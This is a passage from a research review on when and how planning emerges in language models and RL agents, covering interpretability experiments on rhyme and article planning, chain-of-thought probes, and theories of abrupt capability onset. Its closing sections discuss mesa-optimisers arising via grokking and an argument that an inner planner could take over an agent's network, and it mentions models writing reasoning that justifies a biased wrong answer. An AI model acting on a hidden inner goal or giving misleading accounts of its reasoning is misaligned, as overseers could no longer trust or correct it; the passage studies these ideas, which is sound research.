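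To find these features, the researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that approximates part of the model using many features, few of which are active at once. They then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", at one position in the text at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. The planned ending also affected the words leading up to it. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison it had used to lead up to "rabbit". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

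This is strong evidence of a plan. The two candidate endings look a little like the beginnings of search, though search would also require predicting how each line would turn out and comparing them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Haiku and the transcoder are proprietary, so other groups have looked for the same kind of planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download.

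### An article that depends on the next word

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Their simplest task requires a model to plan only one word ahead, for example by writing "an" if it is about to write "accountant". The test set contained 353 nouns that take "a" and 105 that take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore measured recall separately for each article, meaning how often the model chose that article when it was the correct one.

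All five models wrote "a" more than 80% of the time when the noun required it. The two smallest always wrote "a", even when the noun required "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were progressively better at writing "an" when it was required, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

In a similar task, a model is told that there were five dogs and four went away, and it has to write "is" before it writes "1". The small models got the number right but the verb wrong, and produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could calculate the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb, so an inability to work out what comes next doesn't fully explain their failures.

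### What exists below the threshold

Inside the models, planning grows more gradually. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", that activated other features favouring "an". In the two interventions described earlier, setting the noun features to zero made the correct article less probable, and boosting them fivefold made it much more probable, with slightly larger gains in larger models. Nearly all of the effect was in sentences that needed "an", which makes sense because a model that writes "a" by default needs no plan to get the other sentences right.

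The interventions also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often chose the wrong article. These models therefore had part of the mechanism. To find what was missing, the researchers counted the active features for planned nouns in the "an" sentences. The two smallest models had very few. The 4- and 8-billion models had many when they chose correctly and notably fewer when they chose wrongly. The 14-billion model had many in both cases. The 4- and 8-billion models seem to have the right connections but don't reliably activate the features that feed into them.

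Gradual growth in planning can look like a threshold when only the output is visible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's tendency to write "a" has a strength of 3, and each active feature for "accountant" adds 1 in favour of "an". With two such features active, the model writes "a". With four active, or two boosted fivefold, it writes "an". The plan's strength grows steadily as more features become active, but the output changes only when that strength exceeds 3.

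The ability therefore looks like it appears at a threshold in model size, partly because an 80% pass mark makes a gradual improvement look sudden, but the mechanism is already partly present in models below that size. The evidence for gradual growth is imperfect because the counts depend on separate transcoders for the five models, and a transcoder can miss features. However, the boosting results also suggest gradual growth, and they don't depend on the counts being complete.

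The apparent threshold also depends on the task. In the "is" and "are" task, the 8-billion-parameter model already scored perfectly. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model produced the rarer "la" in more than 60% of the cases where it was correct, and few features for the planned noun were active. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". When the researchers transplanted planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the share of cases in which the measure word changed as expected rose with model size from about 20% to 52%.

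It would be misleading to name one size at which Qwen-3 models begin to plan. Hanna and Ameisen think that models acquire planning piecemeal, learning the most common and useful cases first and using different circuits for different tasks. If planning is a collection of separate habits, as Schmied describes it, we would expect roughly this from networks trained on human text.

### Couplets: how far ahead?

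Rhyming at the end of a line may require planning much further ahead than choosing an article such as "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound.

Surprisingly, the larger models rhymed even though they wrote most of the second line without preparing to. Features that mark the approaching end of a line then made the models attend to the end of the first line, retrieve the sound they had to match, and favour words with that sound. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, all the models except the smallest rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Some then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

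To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and inserted those for the sound of another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, and the words in the middle of the second line changed too. But these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word from both the original and altered lines and asked the model to finish each, still steering it towards the new sound, it produced the new rhyme about equally often. If the model had planned the altered line around the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to finish with it. They conclude that even the large models seldom plan far ahead when they write couplets.

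In some exceptions, the model seemed to plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers activated such features while the models were continuing children's stories. In one story, a girl originally saw a cat and started to follow it, but after the intervention she "saw a cat in the night". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often, but even at 14 billion weights, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, led up to it properly and made sense.

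Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and report planning in all of them, though weaker in the small ones. Their intervention needs no transcoder. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculate

s = 1.5 · (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

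and add s to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. A model that had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when they steered it towards words like "light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text said what it should rhyme with. The earlier words of the line must have made the rhyme more likely.

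These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. "Bathed in a golden" already suggests "light", so a model that settled on its rhyme only three or four words before the end of the line would pass Maar and colleagues' test. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass and may be too hard, because strong steering towards a sound could hide a small advantage from well-chosen words. Their results for the larger models slightly favoured preparation. Together, the studies suggest that open models of this size often prepare for a rhyme over a few words, but rarely over a whole line.

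In question answering, Maar and colleagues found that steering a model towards a noun beginning with a consonant also made it write "a" more often and "an" less often. This held in all 23 models, including some close to the size at which Qwen-3 always chose "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's task. Steering strengthens the noun's representation, much as the fivefold boost did, so it may reveal a connection that is otherwise too weak to affect the choice of article.

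### Does the plan move to the line break?

Steering at the last word of the first line is ambiguous evidence of planning, because that word determines the rhyme. Changing its activations may only change how the model represents the first line, so that it later attends back to that word and rhymes with the wrong sound. The line break has no sound of its own, so if changing the activations there redirects the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that position before starting the second line.

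Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both positions in 14 models from three open families. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fright", replaced its activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear", and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One second line, for example, ended with "someone would appear". The table gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at all layers. Sizes are in billions of weights, and the results are in the same order as the sizes.

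| Family | Sizes | Replaced at the last word (%) | Replaced at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76 | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37, 78, 90, 85 | 1, 0, 0, 67 |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59, 87, 79, 75 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on the line break. In its early layers, the last word controlled the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect of replacing the last word fell sharply while the effect of replacing the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. Passing the altered information through only these five heads produced 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the single most effective layer.

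Probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, and the signal there generally grew with size. In Gemma 3, the probes' advantage at the line break over the next position rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. But replacing that information had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models or the smaller Gemma models, so probes alone would have given a very different impression.

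Ma and Rui's results are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's. For Qwen3, both studies find that the end of the first line influences the rhyme, that this influence grows steadily with model size, and that there is little sign of a plan covering the whole line. The features for "accountant" are active just before the article, but in a task that Ma and Rui did not study. The results would conflict only if the absence of a planning site at the line break meant that a model doesn't plan at all. Ma and Rui also supplied the first few words of the second line and measured only its rhyme, so they did not test whether the model chose the words before the rhyme to lead up to it.

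In Qwen3, the influence of the last word rises in small steps with size, but in Gemma 3, the influence of the line break rises from 0% at 12 billion weights to 67% at 27 billion. This is the closest these studies come to showing a threshold in the mechanism itself, though without results for sizes in between, we can't tell how narrow it is. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the line break in the older Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights but not in Llama with 70 billion. Something in the models' design or training must also matter, but Ma and Rui leave open what it is.

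Attempts to repeat the Claude result in very small models have failed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, using publicly available transcoders. Activating a rhyming word changed the next word most when it was done at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. This is weak evidence about planning, because randomly chosen features also had most of their effect there. At the line break, the intervention had a strong but brief effect. When the model had a whole line to write, the inserted word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme at the end unchanged.

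Some of this may reflect the tools. In one 0.6-billion-parameter model, steering towards the same rhyme family with features from one transcoder raised the probability of the inserted word to 0.0091, while features from another raised it to only 0.0000015. Jacopin also searched only for features that directly promote a rhyming word, which could miss a plan in some other format. The last experiment therefore used no transcoder and replaced all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not a refutation of it, which seems right given how much smaller these models are.

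### Before and after further training

All of these comparisons use finished models, but some include two versions of the same model. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model, and then train it further, for instance to follow instructions. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is therefore a checkpoint study with only two checkpoints.

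The planning site in Gemma passes this test at the earlier point. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme by intervening at the line break in the base versions of both the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. Training on text prediction was evidently enough to produce the site, without any reward for writing good poems. Further training may have strengthened planning in general, since instruction-tuned models rhymed better and tended to score higher on the study's measures of planning.

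Qwen-3's base and instruction-tuned models did better on different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models with at least 1.7 billion weights recalled "an" somewhat better than their instruction-tuned versions. In the "is" and "are" task, only the instruction-tuned models recalled "is" reliably. The base models could do the arithmetic but didn't reliably use the result to choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the training data explains the difference, because the "an" sentences resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning involves a lot of mathematics. This again looks more like planning that develops separately in different areas than one ability that switches on.

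Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why text prediction may produce planning rather late. Planning backwards from a word is hard to learn because the model needs both a representation of the word and a way to prepare for it that suits the particular sentence, so simpler improvements may come first. The model also always continues from the true text during this training, even after a bad prediction. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it incurs a small loss on that token, but then it sees "an" and can predict "accountant" as usual. A model trained by reinforcement learning on text it wrote itself has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect such training to put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test this.

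The best-known observation from that kind of training concerns the written plans of R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of thought with more reflective wording, such as "wait". Other researchers replied that base models already wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning. If so, the training only made an existing habit more common.

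In either case, counting reflective words doesn't show when planning begins. A model can write "wait" and then repeat the same step, or it can change its approach without saying so. Even a real increase in written revision wouldn't show whether the model's activations had changed in how far ahead they represent upcoming text.

### What written reasoning shows about internal plans

Models sometimes seem to choose an answer before writing the reasoning for it. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote chains of thought that justified it. They interpret this as backward planning over whole paragraphs, in which the model plans the answer internally and then writes reasoning that leads to it. But there is another explanation, similar to the one for steering at the last word of a line. The biasing text usually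 stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every step, so the model could drift towards the suggested answer without holding it in its activations from the start.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its chain of thought, across 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about these tasks. They regarded the second model as an upper bound on internal planning because its reasoning was shorter and more decisive, at roughly 1,000 characters per problem compared with more than 10,000.

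One task was to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. When the models had to answer at once, they did little better than guessing, even though the whole sequence was in the prompt and they could in principle have known the answer before writing anything. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, the probes' accuracy also stayed close to 50% while the model counted through the digits, and passed 90% only after the last one. In a task about whether two points in a network belong to the same loop, the probes could likewise read the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

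Here, the model works out the solution by writing the steps in its chain of thought, rather than finding it internally first and then writing it down. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models plan only a short way ahead. On easier tasks, the probes could predict the answer early to some extent, but they became reliable only near the end. The researchers interpret the early signal as a rough guess from familiar patterns, not a precise plan.

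The probes were trained only on the final answer, so they couldn't detect a plan for the procedure. A model could start with a plan to count the digits one by one and then report the result, before it has computed the result. The written steps would be the actions of that plan.

The results bear on Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that reinforcement learning encourages internal planning. In this model, such training produced accurate and compact written reasoning, but the answer still appeared in the activations only at the last moment. The model could get its reward by writing down the intermediate steps, so the training did little to favor working them out in advance. Tasks that reward a correct answer but leave no room for written steps would be a fairer test of the suggestion.

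The early signals still have a practical use. Xu and colleagues used patterns in the activations to decide when Qwen3-32B could skip its chain of thought. The model could skip it on up to 16.2% of problems, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03.

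## What makes the onset of an ability abrupt or gradual?

In the longer Sokoban run, the planning effect rose steeply within the first few percent of training. The Qwen-3 models seemed to acquire planning once they reached a certain size, although the mechanism had grown more gradually. Researchers have seen similar jumps in abilities unrelated to planning, such as arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions, and have four main explanations for them. A jump may come from how researchers score the ability, from parts that don't help until all of them work, from a general solution that forms slowly while the model still relies on a memorised one, or from a switch between competing solutions. The explanations lead to different predictions about planning, and several could be true at once.

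### Scores that hide gradual progress

Suppose a network has to carry out a 20-step plan, gets each step right with probability p, and fails if it makes a single mistake. Its success rate is then p²⁰. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn the same relation round to find how many steps a network can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step plan | Steps completed half the time |
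|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 |

Someone who tested only 20-step plans would see almost all of them fail at a per-step accuracy of 0.80 and most succeed at 0.99, even if per-step accuracy had risen steadily in between.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score explains most of the sudden abilities reported in larger language models. GPT-3 models of different sizes seemed to acquire four-digit addition abruptly when an answer counted only if every digit was right. When the researchers counted the wrong digits instead, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a public collection of test tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two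 scores, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. These examples compare models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model.

Success in Sokoban is also all-or-nothing, because a level counts as unsolved even if only one box is off its target. A slowly improving planning loop could therefore easily produce a steep rise in solved levels. For example, if each step of a 20-step plan is 90% accurate and the loop corrects half of the mistakes, accuracy per step rises to 95%, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right roughly triples. If scoring fully explained the steep rise in the planning effect, a graded measure, such as the share of a planned route that is correct, would climb steadily over the same checkpoints.

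The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the network never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption is false for real models. They gave language models a dictionary of words with numbers attached, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total, so the models had nothing to plan. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, with 32 billion weights, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its attempts. Accuracy fell further when the researchers put more errors into the model's earlier answers. Models that reasoned in writing before answering didn't show this further drop. A sudden gain on long tasks can therefore come from more reliable execution, even if the network plans no better.

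Several later papers dispute that the choice of score explains every abrupt jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests using the probability the model gave the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, and then rose. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, that remain discontinuous under other scores. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps, which divides the overall gain by the typical gain between neighbouring model sizes. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on this statistic, below the cut-off, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions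 in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output jumped at the same point in training, so one badly chosen score is unlikely to be the cause.

These replies show that some jumps remain when the score is changed, but they don't show this for planning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of the theory, sensibly suggests trusting a jump more if it also remains when the prompt and test cases are changed, and if evidence about the mechanism supports it. The evidence about the mechanism gives little support to the jump in Qwen-3's use of "an", because the smaller models already had part of the mechanism.

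### Jumps that depend on the run

Most comparisons of model sizes use one trained model per size, so chance variation between training runs can also look like a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, networks that could add the longer numbers and networks that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous score. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success.

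So each network either had the ability or lacked it, while the probability of acquiring it changed smoothly. There was also a real threshold, since no single-layer network succeeded, however wide it was. But this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained one network per size could easily have put the threshold in the wrong place.

The same could be true of the planning site in Gemma 3, which the 27-billion-parameter model had and the 12-billion-parameter model lacked. The smaller model might develop the site if it were trained again from a different starting point. Conversely, averaging many runs can make an abrupt onset look gradual. If planning begins abruptly in every run but at different times, the average rises gradually. Only the separate curves can distinguish this from planning that grows gradually in every run.

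### Parts that are useless alone

If a planning loop lacks any of its parts for proposing, predicting, judging and acting, the others may achieve nothing. Suppose that there are n parts with strengths a₁ to aₙ, each between 0 and 1, and that performance is their product. The loss, which training reduces, is then

L = (1 − a₁a₂…aₙ)² / 2

Training strengthens each part in proportion to how much that would reduce the loss. For the first part, this gives

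da₁/dt = (1 − a₁a₂…aₙ) · a₂a₃…aₙ

The second factor is the product of all the other parts, so a part gets almost no training signal while the others are weak. If all the parts start equal, they stay equal, the loss becomes (1 − aⁿ)² / 2, and each part grows at the rate

da/dt = aⁿ⁻¹ (1 − aⁿ)

The table shows what happens when every part starts at a strength of 0.1. The time units are arbitrary.

| Parts (n) | Performance at the start | Time until performance reaches 50% | Time it takes to rise from 10% to 90% |
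|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 50 | 1.8 |

Adding parts makes the wait far longer but hardly changes the length of the rise. With four parts, the rise takes up less than 4% of the time needed to reach 90%, so it counts as abrupt by the definition used for planning. Changing the score would not make the onset look much more gradual, because the parts hardly grow during the wait. Three quarters of the way through the wait, each part has only doubled in strength, and performance has risen from 0.01% to 0.16%.

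Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) use a model of this general kind, in which parameters multiply each other, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They derive exact curves for how each skill appears as training time, data or network size increases.

The starting strength matters almost as much as the number of parts. If four parts start at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the wait falls from 50 units to about 12. A large network has many candidates for each part, and some may start closer to what the task requires, which would shorten the wait further.

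The parts of a planner may, however, be useful on their own. Suppose each part in the example also earns a small reward of its own, so that it grows at the rate aⁿ⁻¹(1 − aⁿ) + 0.1(1 − a). With four parts, the time to reach 50% falls from 50 units to about 5. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes almost two units, but this is now more than a quarter of the time needed to reach 90%. Even a weak reward for the separate parts can therefore make an abrupt onset fairly gradual.

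At least some parts probably do have such rewards. The Sokoban agents learn to predict their return, v(h), as part of the standard training rule, so they are trained directly to judge the position they are in. They would still have to apply this judgement to positions they only imagine. Heuristics already propose actions and carry them out. Language models are trained directly to predict, though they predict text rather than the results of their own choices. Treating all four parts as equally weak and useless alone therefore probably exaggerates how abruptly planning begins.

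The route-extending circuit in the trained Sokoban agent also suggests that a planner can be useful before it is complete, because even a route of two or three squares can prevent a bad push. If training strengthened this circuit slowly, the agent's plans would get longer gradually. By contrast, the mechanism that lets one route suppress another seems useless until the network can represent at least two routes, so it might develop later and more quickly.

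Skills can also arrive in sequence. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) calls this the domino effect and suggests that it may happen because some tasks are more common than others or because one skill builds on another. If planning arrived this way, checkpoints would show a series of small onsets instead of one large one. The order in which an agent meets its tasks could also matter. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, note that practising the components of a complex task first can determine whether a learner acquires the whole task quickly, slowly or never. The platform game Ruthenis imagined has a similar training schedule, since it gets harder in stages. His prediction of gradual growth may therefore depend partly on that schedule, and an agent that faced the hardest levels from the start might take much longer to begin improving and then improve more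 suddenly.

### Grokking

Some networks learn their training examples perfectly but fail on new ones, then suddenly begin to get the new ones right after much more training. Researchers at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small network that adds two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock face with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

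The researchers worked out the algorithm that the fully trained network uses. It turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations using trigonometric identities, and reads off the sum. The network does this at five frequencies, so the researchers could look for the algorithm at earlier checkpoints. They kept only the part of the output at those frequencies to measure how well the general algorithm worked by itself. They also measured how well the network did on its training pairs with that part removed.

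These measures divide the training into three phases. The network memorised for the first 1,400 epochs. The general algorithm then formed until epoch 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs barely moved. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the network lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped only then. Weight decay, a part of the training rule that pushes weights towards zero, favoured this change because the general algorithm needed smaller weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same phases, though partly overlapping, in networks that learned other mathematical operations. According to the paper, the jump comes so late because a network can get new cases right only when the general solution is present and the memorised one is gone.

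So a jump in behaviour can follow thousands of epochs of steady growth inside the network. But the researchers could see this growth only because they already knew the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures by analysing the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. They could do something similar with the Sokoban agent, whose circuit is known. At each checkpoint, they could test the agent once with only the channels that hold planned routes and once with only those channels removed, then compare how well it does.

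### Could a planner appear through grokking?

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a forum post from 2022, argued that an inner optimiser could emerge suddenly in this way. It imagines a reinforcement learning agent that has memorised a very complicated policy in a richly structured environment. A planner that works out the same actions could be much simpler than the memorised policy. According to the post, handing some situations over to the planner makes the whole network simpler if

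complexity of the memorised actions > complexity of the planner + complexity of specifying the situations

For instance, suppose a planner requires 500 units of some resource, and each kind of situation requires 40 units to memorise but only 10 to recognise and pass to the planner. The planner saves 30 units per kind, so planning requires fewer units in total than memorising once there are at least 17 kinds.

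The inequality compares a finished planner with no planner. A partly formed planner would also need weights but would replace few memorised answers or none, so weight decay alone would tend to remove it. The post says that the planner "bubbles up", but doesn't explain how training gets through this stage. In modular addition, training got through it because the growing algorithm gradually took over from the memorised solution on the training pairs. A planner could form the same way if, as the post suggests, its early versions handled easy situations. It would then grow gradually inside the network, and only its effect on new situations would be sudden.

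Whether an ability appears abruptly also depends on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other pressure towards simplicity. When the networks received enough data, the gap between their performance on familiar and new examples disappeared. An agent trained on many different Sokoban levels has much less opportunity to memorise them than a network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums. LawrenceC, a reader of the post, similarly objected that language models' training differs materially from the setups in which grokking occurs.

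The timing measured in Sokoban also makes the post's explanation, grokking, unlikely for this agent. Most of the planning effect appeared while the agent was still learning ordinary levels. With grokking, the agent would have done well on its training levels for a long time before it started to plan and suddenly coped with new ones. Agents that train on a small, fixed set of levels might behave differently.

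According to the post, a large network in ordinary training may grok many things at once, so that the separate jumps add up to a smooth curve. This may be true, but it makes the post's argument much harder to test, because the absence of a visible jump would no longer count against it.

A jump can also occur without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, errors on familiar and new examples still fell sharply, but at the same time. LawrenceC suggested, in line with the point about multiplying parts, that simple, general solutions often exist but need many components to work together. If that is what makes planning abrupt, an agent could start planning suddenly even if it had never memorised anything.

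### How many tasks make a network stop memorising?

Whether a network memorises or finds a general method may depend on how many different tasks it meets. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this on a problem for which they could calculate the best possible answer. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of a list x and the result

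y = w · x + noise

and after each one it has to predict the next result. A network that has memorised its training tasks can work out which of them fit the examples and average their answers. A general method, called ridge regression, instead estimates w from the examples and works for lists that the network has never met.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. Its performance on new tasks improved well before the number of training tasks reached the threshold that the paper reports, between 16,384 and 32,768. Training on more examples of the same tasks makes the network behave more like the memoriser below this threshold and more like the general method above it. In the standard setup with 32,768 tasks, the network saw about 3,900 examples of each task, so it had enough opportunity to memorise them.

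*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the same two kinds of solution in regression, in a classification task and in a task about drawing balls from urns. The contrast is similar to that between storing moves for each Sokoban layout and planning on whatever layout appears. It also resembles the earlier calculation in which search with a set-up overhead was worthwhile only above a certain variety of environments. If planning works similarly, agents trained on few layouts would memorise routes however long they trained, while agents trained on enough layouts would move towards planning. Researchers could test this by training copies of one agent on different numbers of levels. They would also have to examine the agents' internals, because a good general heuristic can work on new levels too.

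An ability can depend on a threshold in the number of training tasks and still develop gradually during training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) tracks a simplified network during training on both sides of such a threshold. With 10 training tasks, the error on new tasks rises as the network memorises. With 100, the error falls steadily throughout training. A small change in the number of tasks near the threshold could therefore determine whether planning develops at all, but planning might still develop gradually.

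Raventós and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed before a network stopped memorising, whereas more or wider layers raised it, presumably because larger networks can memorise more. A larger network may therefore not always be more likely to plan. The Qwen-3 results don't contradict this, since text is so varied that even the largest of those models may be far above any such threshold. Smaller networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 tasks learned the general method first and then gradually shifted towards memorisation.

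### Stages in reinforcement learning

A theory from 2026 predicts switches of this kind over the course of training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) compare solutions by the quantity

n · G + λ · log n

and the solution with the lowest value wins. Here n is the number of attempts the agent has learned from, and G is its regret, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible. The complexity λ is lower if many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well. Regret is multiplied by n and complexity only by log n, so a simple, mediocre policy can win early and a complex, better one later. If the better policy lowers regret by δG and adds δλ to complexity, the switch comes at the n* for which

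n* / log n* = δλ / δG

If the better policy adds 100 to complexity and lowers regret by 0.1, the switch comes after about 9,100 attempts. Under the theory, the odds between the two policies depend exponentially on their difference in this quantity. With 5% fewer attempts, the odds favour the simple policy by more than 10¹⁷ to 1, and with 5% more, they favour the complex policy by a similar margin. If the better policy adds the same complexity but lowers regret by only 0.05, the switch comes after about 19,800 attempts.

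Elliott and colleagues tested the idea with an agent that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could be anywhere. In a typical run, the agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. It stayed with each policy for a long time and changed to the next relatively quickly. The estimated complexity rose at each change and averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. Some runs skipped the middle stage. When the researchers discounted future rewards less, so that long detours reduced the return by less, the agent took longer to adopt the second policy, as we would expect if a smaller gain in return delays the switch.

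This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can proceed in stages, but none of the stages needs planning. The grid has no internal obstacles, so an agent that always steps towards the cheese will reach it by a shortest path. The theory describes an idealised learner that weighs all possible parameter settings, and Elliott and colleagues say that exactly how this relates to ordinary training remains open.

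For planning, the theory would predict a long period in which heuristics dominate, then a fairly quick change. The delay would depend on how much extra return planning brings, so planning would come late in levels where greedy pushing usually works and early in levels full of traps. Elliott and colleagues point out that a later policy may use a fundamentally different algorithm instead of refining the earlier one, whereas Ruthenis expects refinement throughout. Estimates of complexity at successive Sokoban checkpoints could help decide between the two views, since a rise in steps would favour distinct stages and a smooth rise would favour continuous refinement.

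The prediction changes if a planner is simpler than the collection of heuristics it competes with, as *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* supposes. The formula then favours the planner at every n, because it is both simpler and better, so there is no switching point. Any delay before planning would have to come from the difficulty of reaching the planner through small changes to the weights, a difficulty the idealised learner does not have.

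## Does planning take over the network once it is there?

Ruthenis expects a planning loop, once formed, to keep gaining influence until it controls almost everything the agent does. It could instead remain a minor part of the network. There seem to be no direct tests of this claim. The best available evidence comes from animals that form habits and from small networks in which one learned strategy displaces another.

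### The argument for a takeover

In Ruthenis's divided network, the planner finds plans for the agent to carry out and modifies the heuristics, which often conflict with its plans. At first the planner has little effect on behaviour, because the heuristics have more weight in the final decision and it can change only a few of them.

Training then increases the influence of whichever component brings more return. Ruthenis thinks this will be the planner, because planning only develops in environments that are too complex for heuristics.

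Ruthenis adds a feedback loop to the claim that the better algorithm wins. The planner looks for return wherever its world model predicts some, so it leads the agent into places and strategies that were rare in training. In the platform game, it might find a route along the roof of a level, where the agent has hardly ever been. The heuristics have no good responses there, but the planner can still work out what to do. Its advantage therefore grows, training gives it more influence over the agent's actions, and it leads the agent further from familiar situations. Meanwhile, it rewrites heuristics in one narrow area and then in neighbouring ones, until the network behaves as a single agent with a single goal.

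Ruthenis thinks something similar happened in humans, with instincts such as closing our eyes in bright light as the heuristics. By planning, people left the environments in which those instincts had evolved and even created new ones, in the form of society and technology.

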